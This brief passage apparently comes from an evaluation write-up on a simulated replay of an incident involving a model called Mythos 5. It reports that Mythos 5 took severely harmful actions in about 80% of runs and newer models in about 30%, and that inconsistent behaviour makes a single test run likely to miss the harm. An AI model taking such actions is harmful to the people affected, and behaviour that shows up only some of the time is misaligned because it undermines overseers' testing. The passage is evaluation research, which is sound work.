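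In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Anthropic's newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. When each run is scored as pass or fail, error-incoherence rises from about 0.2 for Mythos 5 to about 0.7 for the newer models. The newer models do harm less often, but a tester who ran the scenario only once would have about a 70% chance of seeing nothing wrong, up from about 20% with Mythos 5.
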